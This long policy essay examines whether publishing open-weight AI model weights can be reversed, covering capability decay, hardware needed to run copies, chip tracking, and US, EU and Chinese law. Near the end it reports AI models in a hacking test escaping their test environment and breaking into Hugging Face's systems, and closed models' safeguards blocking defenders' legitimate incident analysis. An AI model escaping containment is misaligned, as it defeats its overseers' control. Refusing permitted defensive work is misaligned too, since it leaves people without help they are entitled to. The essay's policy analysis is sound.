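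An old model remains as dangerous as ever to a hospital scanner or factory controller that no longer gets updates, because the skill needed to attack such a machine stays the same. Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could do a great deal with a model well short of the frontier, because they need help with many ordinary tasks as well as with finding flaws. He describes hackers supervising teams of AI agents that break into a network and spread through it. Hacking is therefore closer to a threshold harm when the targets are neglected.

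### Threshold harm: biological weapons

The decay argument is much weaker for biological weapons. If a model gives a novice enough help to make a known pathogen, a better model elsewhere does not make that help less useful, because the pathogen and most of the people it would infect are still the same. Pilz and colleagues accept this limit to their argument, warning that biotechnology may favour attackers so strongly that even superior models would not provide an adequate defence.

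A better model might help scientists design a vaccine, but they would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it. In 2020, Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published, and vaccinating most adults took many more months. That was exceptionally fast by historical standards, but still longer than any of the recent gaps between open and closed models.

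The buffer for this ability may already have ended. Toner thought it began in early 2025, when OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In a worst-case test that August, OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b fell below the level the company considered dangerous, but open models have improved a great deal since then. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, although these covered knowledge with peaceful as well as harmful uses. Such tests don't establish that a novice could complete the work in a laboratory.

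Society can still adapt to a threshold harm. Screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks early all make an attack harder or less damaging, though they don't make the model's help any worse. Other changes could help attackers. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use, a novice will need less help, and a model that was once inadequate might become good enough.

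Özcan and colleagues describe the present as a narrow window for societies to prepare while the threats from open models are still fairly limited. For biological threats, preparation has to start before anyone knows whether a particular model is dangerous, because the slowest measures take years and a developer may publish the next model within months.

### How old weights gain new abilities

The weights in a published file never change, but an old model can become more capable as its holders find better ways to train and use it. This makes it different from hidden plutonium, which stays dangerous but doesn't become more so.

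In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model can be made more capable after its release. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights that the Chinese company Alibaba had published four months earlier. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $20 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. On a demanding mathematics competition for American high-school students, the original model answered 8 of 30 questions correctly and the fine-tuned one answered 15. The fine-tuned model got 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

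The worked examples came from a closed Google model. Newer models do overtake older ones, as the decay argument says, but people can also make an older released model more capable by training it on the newer models' answers.

Better tools help attackers even if the model isn't trained further. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their work against Firefox, including building a realistic test environment and running early trials. Once the set-up was in place, each successful attack cost about $1,000. An attacker who published such a set-up would save others most of the initial expense. Running a model also gets cheaper over time, so attackers can afford more attempts.

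Toner says one way her own strategy could fail is if someone discovers techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then end without warning, because the dangerous model would have been public for months or years before anyone knew what it could do. A safety test on the day of release gives only a lower limit on what the weights will eventually make possible. A developer that wants a model to stay below a dangerous level for years has to leave a margin for improvements that no one has invented yet, and there is no accepted way to calculate how large that margin should be.

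There are limits to how much old weights can improve. A model that never learned a fact can't supply it by reasoning longer, so the user has to provide it. On the simulated corporate network, AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, even with a generous computing budget. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can also make some knowledge hard to add back. At some point, switching to a newer open model becomes easier than improving an old one, so the largest gains probably matter most while a model is still among the best attackers can get.

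### Relative advantage and absolute ability

Capability decay is a sound claim about relative advantage. Let *a* be what a released model can do with the best methods known at the time, and *d* the level of ability that defences can withstand. The attacker's advantage is *a − d*, which shrinks whenever *d* grows faster than *a*. Software companies can make this happen by using better models and delivering fixes quickly. But *a* stays the same or rises as people find better ways to use the weights, and a threshold harm becomes possible as soon as *a* reaches the necessary level.

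The distinction greatly affects the total risk from copies that last indefinitely. Suppose a released model creates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in its first year. If improving defences halve that chance every year, the total chance over all future years is about 2 percent. If the chance stays at 1 percent a year, the total reaches 10 percent after ten years and 26 percent after thirty. Vaccines, screening and other defences can also lower the yearly chance of a threshold harm, but governments would have to maintain them for as long as anyone might still have a copy.

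## The hardware needed to run a copy

A government might depend less on these defences if it could control the chips that a copy runs on. Several proposals for AI treaties focus on counting and guarding chips, as nuclear treaties do with plutonium.

Chips can't be copied like files, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all of them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex.

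Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government that wanted to know how most of that computing power was being used could start with these five companies. How much that would help after a release depends on how many chips are needed to run a copy.

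### Many chips to train, a few to run

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A developer has to train the model on trillions of words and wants to finish within months, so it divides the work among thousands of chips. Someone running the finished model needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and produce answers at a tolerable speed.

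Training also takes more memory per weight than running a model does. Besides the weight, the chips must store the correction they are about to make to it and a running record of earlier corrections. In simulations of training on small clusters from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), sixteen Nvidia H100 chips with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total could train a model of at most about 91 billion weights, or about 14 bytes per weight. Running a model usually takes one byte per weight, or half a byte with four-bit compression. The same sixteen chips can therefore run a model roughly 14 to 28 times as large as the largest they could train, less some room for working memory.

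Most proposals for controlling chips rely on the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, where Barnett works, proposes a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach that limit, so a developer who wanted to reach it sooner would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find. A person who downloads a finished model does not need to train it.

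### What fits in an unmonitored cluster

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The minimum number of chips needed to hold a model is the size of its weights divided by 80 gigabytes, rounded up:

*1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips for one terabyte of weights*

Thirteen chips would leave only 40 gigabytes free, which is tight because the model also needs working memory. It stores intermediate results for every word of a conversation to avoid recalculating them, so longer conversations and more simultaneous users require more memory. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the natural choice is two servers, or sixteen chips.

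Sixteen H100s is also the threshold above which the MIRI draft would require governments to register and monitor a cluster. The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the AI computing power of one H100. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model fits with 280 gigabytes to spare.

| Model | Weights | At eight bits per weight | At four bits per weight |
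|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Large 4 | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB, 14 chips | 550 GB, 7 chips |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 trillion | 3,000 GB, 38 chips | 1,500 GB, 19 chips |

Two of the strongest open-weight models outside China would therefore run on hardware that nobody had to declare. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, would not fit on that hardware without heavier compression, which would probably make it less accurate. The limit happens to cover the largest current model, but it would not cover a future one that performed as well with half the weights.

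Scher and colleagues chose a limit of sixteen H100s as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident, and the number fits with their limits on training. They also doubted that governments could enforce a much lower limit. They judged that a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, one with 1,000 may or may not be, and one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They suggest that the limit might have to come down to eight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, which is still enough for Large 4 or Ergo at four bits per parameter.

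The draft allows all this deliberately, because it is meant to stop the training of dangerous models while letting people keep using existing ones. This becomes a serious gap if a dangerous model is already public. Barnett thinks such a model would very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, and that containing it would require finding and monitoring even small clusters.

### Capping memory as well as computing power

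An earlier version of the MIRI draft limited only computing power. Rahman pointed out that some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100 chips come to slightly less than sixteen H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Under the original rule, that cluster could have gone undeclared and held Kimi K3.1 Pro even at eight bits per weight. Rahman proposed also counting a cluster as large if its AI chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and the draft now includes this limit.

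Rahman meant the cap to hinder secret training spread across many small sites, each of which has to hold a full copy of the model. Rahman estimates that it would raise the cost of such a run by about half at 10²⁵ operations. It would do much less to stop people from running models, because training takes 14 bytes of memory per weight and running takes one. The cap also covers only the memory on AI chips. A server's ordinary memory is slower but can hold weights too, and a user who needs few answers may not mind waiting.

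A government could set the memory cap lower, but to exclude a 500-gigabyte model it would have to register the standard eight-chip server, which universities, hospitals and ordinary companies buy for everyday work. Rahman sees the exemption of these servers as an advantage of the 1,280-gigabyte cap. Any memory limit strict enough to keep today's best open models off undeclared hardware would affect many people who have no interest in misusing them.

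### One cluster or a data centre

The owner of a sixteen-chip cluster can run the model, but only on a limited number of tasks at once. If each AI agent, a copy of the model working through a task on its own, needs 10 gigabytes of working memory, the 280 spare gigabytes are enough for 28 agents. Ten thousand agents would need 100 terabytes, which takes 1,250 H100s in addition to those that hold the weights, and probably more to run at a useful speed.

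Some of the worst uses can run on the small cluster. A novice who wants help making a pathogen needs one long conversation. When Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on Firefox, each success cost about $1,000, enough to rent sixteen H100s for 21 hours at $3 per chip-hour. Defrauding millions of people with personalised messages, or having thousands of agents do AI research around the clock, takes a data centre. Limits on hardware could therefore restrain states and large criminal businesses much more than they would a single determined group.

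A large data centre is hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These estimates are for owners who aren't trying to hide anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

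Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. A power company would notice a house drawing that much. Sacramento's utility used to give the police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to help find cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a sixteen-chip cluster. The utility compared the power it sent down each line with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

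A cluster inside a larger business is harder to spot. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide one. That number would be manageable if the aim were to catch secret training, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such clusters. By visiting fewer than 3,000 randomly chosen sites a year, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them within two years.

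By the same arithmetic, inspectors would struggle to find a released model, because its holder needs only one cluster. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single cluster among 235,000 sites, they would have to visit 95 percent of the sites, or about 112,000 a year for two years. The US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The holder could also run the cluster for a few hours at a time, avoiding the steady day-and-night power demand that makes a training site stand out. Parshall's method also needs honest data from the power companies, which a rival government might not provide.

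Many users would rent chips instead of buying them. Some treaty proposals would require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, and Barnett suggests steering small buyers towards renting so that the chips stay in large data centres. Inspectors could then check which models the chips are running. This could stop renters from openly running a banned model, but it wouldn't stop someone who had already bought two servers.

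### How the hardware requirement shrinks

The number of chips needed for a given ability keeps falling. Compression is the simplest reason, since storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the memory a model takes. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on their own computers, where no cloud company can see what they do. The models that fit on a home computer are much smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

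Small models are improving, partly because developers train them on the answers of larger ones. The 32-billion-weight model that Muennighoff and colleagues improved in this way takes up 16 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. It can't store as many facts as a model thirty times its size, so it may learn to imitate a larger model's reasoning more easily than its knowledge. No one can predict which dangerous abilities a smaller model will keep.

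Better training methods have a larger effect over several years. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run takes *N* chips today and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of the same length takes:

*N(t) = N / gᵗ*

A run that now takes 10,000 chips would need only 16 if methods improved 625-fold. Even if chips got no faster, that would take 5.9 years at a 3-fold improvement a year, or 1.6 years at 60-fold. Progress is also uneven, and a large improvement could come without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design modern language models use, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

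Koopmanschap and Barten call the cluster size at which a method of control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, well before the tracking of new chips does. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell to sixteen chips, it would hardly matter whether anyone had released the weights, because many people could train an equivalent model. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research on training methods as well as training itself, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

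The price of using a given ability is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Epoch AI has put the range across tasks at 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

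Much of the saving in these figures comes from newer, smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones, so Kimi K3.1 Pro itself won't necessarily be 13 times cheaper to run next year. A published model's weights take up the same amount of memory unless someone compresses them. But a person who wants a dangerous ability has no reason to insist on a particular model, so a hardware limit that keeps one model off small clusters will work only until a smaller model has that ability.

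### Safeguards built into chips

Governments could rely less on searching if chips reported their location or worked only with permission. Rahman describes how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to coded messages from servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. If thousands of chips stopped replying, the authorities would know something was wrong. Another proposal would make each chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. That would be useful against a released model, since a chip without a licence couldn't run it.

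Several other designs would not stop people from running released weights, because they are meant to prevent training while allowing inference. One is a chip that can run models but can't train them efficiently. Another, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is a limit on how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. Text answers are small enough to get through, but the constant updates that chips exchange during training are not. These designs would let people keep using AI during a ban on training, including people misusing a downloaded model.

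Little of this technology is ready. Barnett and colleagues rate the tracking of shipments from manufacturers as highly ready, because it needs only records and inspectors, but give a low rating to chips that report their own location and to any monitoring of consumer computers. Scher and colleagues expect chip safeguards that could withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop. Rahman warns that most existing chips can't be retrofitted with such features. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that sits beside the chip and supervises it. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then attach it to chips already in use, though someone would still have to find those chips first.

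Gomes argues that governments should focus on safeguards of this kind and let weights circulate. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so for much of the world a downloaded model is the most realistic way to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. Gomes also expects restrictions on weights to drive people towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers. The point about access is strong, but the safeguards could come too late to make a dangerous release safe, because people can run the model on today's chips while engineers are still designing them.

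Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate for three years, today's chips would make up only about 6 percent of it. That smaller share is little comfort where sixteen chips are enough to run a copy, because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. It would be more reassuring to a government worried about who had the largest data centre.

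### Unaccounted chips and the problem of 1955

The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI estimated this from financial reports and analysts' figures because exact sales numbers are often secret. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later count of 20.2 million chips and report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

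Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. Epoch AI had looked only for large data centres, and those it had located held just 15 percent of the chips.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because their paperwork is false. In 2025 the US Department of Justice broke up one network that, according to Gomes, had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $500,000 per sixteen-chip cluster, $160 million would buy about 320 clusters, each able to run a one-terabyte model.

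A million missing chips out of 20.2 million is a gap of about 5 percent, nearly twice the 2.7 percent of American plutonium that was unaccounted for in 1994. The comparison makes chips look a little harder to track than they are, because the plutonium figure came from a government with full access to its own records, while the chip figure comes from outsiders using public information. A government could narrow the gap considerably by requiring every owner to register and penalizing those who didn't.

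Registration would have to account for nearly every chip to rule out a single small cluster. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon, which is about one part in 12,000 of the American stock. Sixteen chips are about one part in 1.3 million of the world's stock. Ruling out a hidden cluster large enough to run a dangerous model would therefore require accounts about a hundred times as precise as those needed to rule out one hidden bomb, and nuclear accountants have never come close even to the precision needed for plutonium. If the million missing chips are about as powerful as H100s, they would make 62,500 clusters of sixteen.

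The task is much easier for a data centre with 10,000 chips. Such a centre holds one in every 2,000 chips in the stock, and inspectors can also look for its electricity use and cooling.

Chips are harder to maintain than plutonium because they fail with use. According to figures Rahman cites, Meta's hardware failed about once every 50,000 chip-hours when it trained one of its Llama models. At that rate, sixteen chips running constantly would have a failure about every four months, and the owner would need spare parts and someone to fit them. A secret stock of chips should therefore shrink with use, particularly if manufacturers sell replacements only to registered owners. But chips kept switched off would probably last much longer, and a group that needs a model for only a few weeks may never have a failure.

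Governments could also create hidden stocks deliberately. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might secretly buy chips in advance, and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to declare their clusters. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

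## What law can do before and after a release

A government can regulate the organisations that train, publish, host and sell access to large models even if it can't find every hidden cluster. Nearly all of these organisations work openly, with offices, customers and bank accounts, and they usually obey legal orders. After a release, a government keeps much of its power over them but has very little over a private person with a copy of the weights.

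### Rules that apply before publication

If a law stops a company from training a dangerous model, there are no weights to copy. Once the model exists, the same law can affect only later models. Before publication, a single known company holds the weights, so a regulator can still order tests, delay the release or forbid it. Özcan and colleagues propose using a risk assessment at this stage to determine how open each model may be.

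In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the first American export rule on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with some exceptions for companies from allied countries. The rule exempted published weights, because US export law generally doesn't cover technology that anyone can get. A company could therefore need a licence to send its weights to a single foreign customer but could publish them without one.

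The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available, but this meant that each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so its effectiveness is unknown.

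American state laws on frontier models mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. It treats publishing weights as deployment, so an open-weight developer must publish the same safety information as a closed one. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law forbids a company to publish weights or requires it to recover them afterward. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, but this duty doesn't cover weights they have already published.

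The first version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded, and legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a government the power to undo a release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act excuses open-weight developers from some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the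 model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

The Act defines withdrawal as a measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. For an open-weight model, the developer could delete its own download page and ask Hugging Face and other sites to do the same. The Act defines recall as a measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. A developer can't do any of this to copies that other people hold. The definitions were also written for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, so lawyers could argue about how they apply to a bare file of weights.

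The word "aiming" suggests that the Commission would judge a developer mainly by its efforts. The developer could warn its known customers, publish a safer replacement and end its contracts with companies that offer the model as a service. A European bank would probably stop using the model after such a warning, but a criminal would ignore it.

Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Someone who removes the safeguards and reposts the model would therefore usually have none of a provider's duties, and the original developer, which has those duties, can't control the altered version.

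### Hosting sites and cloud companies

After a model's weights are published, the most useful targets for the law are the companies that make the model easy to get and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after the weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

After a release, the law can target sites that host the weights. If a US law required Hugging Face to remove a model, most casual users would lose their usual way of getting it, and so would companies whose servers download the weights each time they start. But ModelScope, a site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, offers many of the same models and would not have to obey. A government could instead make hosts liable for harm that a model causes. Hosts would then have a reason to look for dangerous models before anyone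 complained, but a cautious host might also delete thousands of harmless ones.

Sharma (2026) says in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that an outright ban on downloading weights might not survive in an American court. The government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Prosecutors spent about three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, whose encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet, and dropped the case in 1996. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might give model weights less protection, since people can't read them the way they read source code.

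Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the hardware needed to run the most capable models at full capacity can cost millions of dollars. Many users therefore pay a cloud company to run the model for them, and a regulator could order that company to stop. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, Sharma notes, so at least some of these businesses should be easy to identify. A customer who rents bare chips and loads a private copy is harder to stop, because the cloud company would have to check what its customers are running.

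### Business users and private holders

A government has the most power over what it buys and uses itself. Sharma finds that every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through public purchasing. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Sharma compares this with the American effort to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from rural telephone networks. Congress set aside $1.9 billion at first, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later. Replacing a model is usually much cheaper, because a business can delete the file and run another on the same machines, though a business that has built many products on one family of models may find it costly to change. Deleting one business's copy also doesn't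 remove anyone else's.

A legislature could make private possession of the weights a crime, as many countries do with child sexual abuse material. In 2025 the British government proposed up to five years in prison for possessing AI tools designed to generate such material. A possession offence would let the police charge someone who has a model on their computer, even if they can't prove what that person did with it. It would also frighten some people into deleting their copies, but the police would find most of the remaining ones only while investigating something else.

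The British proposal is easier to enforce fairly than a ban on a frontier model, because it covers tools made for a crime. Kimi K3, by contrast, writes ordinary software and answers everyday questions. A ban on possessing it would turn researchers and small companies into offenders unless they deleted their copies in time, and juries might be reluctant to convict them.

### The American order of June 2026

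On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Khawam explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time.

The government appeared to believe that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute. FDD's *Beijing Grapples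 With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government had lifted the controls by 9 July, less than four weeks later.

The order shows how far a government can reverse the release of a closed model. The government ended access for hundreds of millions of people with one letter to one company. It later restored that access, so if the order was a mistake, the damage was temporary. If the model had been open-weight, officials could not have ended access by writing to a single company.

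The order's legal basis is less secure than its practical effect. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. If a court decided that it doesn't, the government would need another law to close a hosted model this way.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

Chinese officials had similar worries. In early July they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

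On 16 July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.7 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model then available. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5. The company published the weights on 27 July, about six weeks after the American order shut down Fable 5. K3's hacking ability seems to have been weaker than its general ability, since a US and British government assessment cited by Webster rated leading Chinese models as significantly behind in cyberattacks.

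Before Moonshot published the weights, American officials threatened to punish it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of large-scale covert distillation, that is, training its model on answers from American models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The administration was also reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

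The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Adding Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy what it needs to train its next model, but wouldn't in itself stop Americans from downloading the current one. Treasury sanctions can go further and forbid Americans to deal with a company, though someone who already has the weights needs no further dealings with it. The liability order is the only one of these measures that would directly target the spread of copies, and it would apply only within the United States.

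The threats were also mainly about theft. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 entirely on its own data, the model would have been just as easy to misuse. Uren cites two researchers, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains most of Kimi K3's performance. China's commerce ministry answered on 27 July that companies in both countries commonly use distillation (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026, in translation).

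More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, signed a letter defending open weights, published on 24 July as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure.

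Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever asked for one. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

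Both sides had commercial reasons for their views. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, rent out computers or host models, and they earn more when customers can run models from many developers. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. The letter and Amodei's statement agree on more than the quarrel suggested, since neither supports a ban and both say that developers can't control weights after publishing them. They disagree about whether open weights usually help defenders more than attackers, and Amodei wants each model tested to settle the question.

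### What Beijing decided

Chinese President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source. Many observers took this as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster thinks they overlooked the next part of the speech, in which Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two aims.

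Beijing had good reasons to support open weights. Open weights put Chinese technology into products around the world, and the Jamestown Foundation describes them as a hedge against American chip controls. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, because people in China must identify themselves to get online and would struggle to reach a large audience unnoticed. He thinks a serious threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to change it.

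On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that most other AI technology would remain exportable, with simplified licences for open-source releases, and that the controls would not cover anything already in the public domain. The ministry cited the misuse of AI to write malicious software as one reason for the controls.

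The American order of June cut foreigners off from a hosted service, while China's draft leaves hosted services alone and covers the transfer of the technology itself. If the aim is to prevent harm that can't be undone, China has chosen the better target, because only the transfer can't be reversed. China's exemption for technology already in the public domain resembles the one in the American rule of January 2025. Both governments had concluded that export controls would not help with weights that everyone already has.

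Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day the ministry published the draft. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews.com, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account said that AI companies could continue business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents the policy as a demonstration that Beijing can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* instead describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

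The public consultation closed on 15 November, but in early December the registration duty still applied while companies waited for final rules. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November on Hugging Face, an American company's site, so the liability that Washington considered in July had evidently not kept Chinese weights off American hosts. The industry letter had opposed broad restrictions on open models, and in practice there were none. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing of open and closed models in every country had not been adopted.

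### Whether a ban would reach the right people

Amodei objects that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would miss the people he worries about, since terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The objection is strong against that particular ban, which would take models away from the users least likely to misuse them without affecting any other copies.

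Removing a model from hosting sites can still limit some misuse. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticises limiting access through one provider by asking whether this controls a capability or only "who can use it easily". But controlling who can use a model easily has some value when the harm comes from many people with little skill or patience, as with faked sexual images of classmates, though it would hardly slow a determined group.

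Restrictions can also deprive defenders of a useful tool. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uren reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They said the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data had to leave the company.

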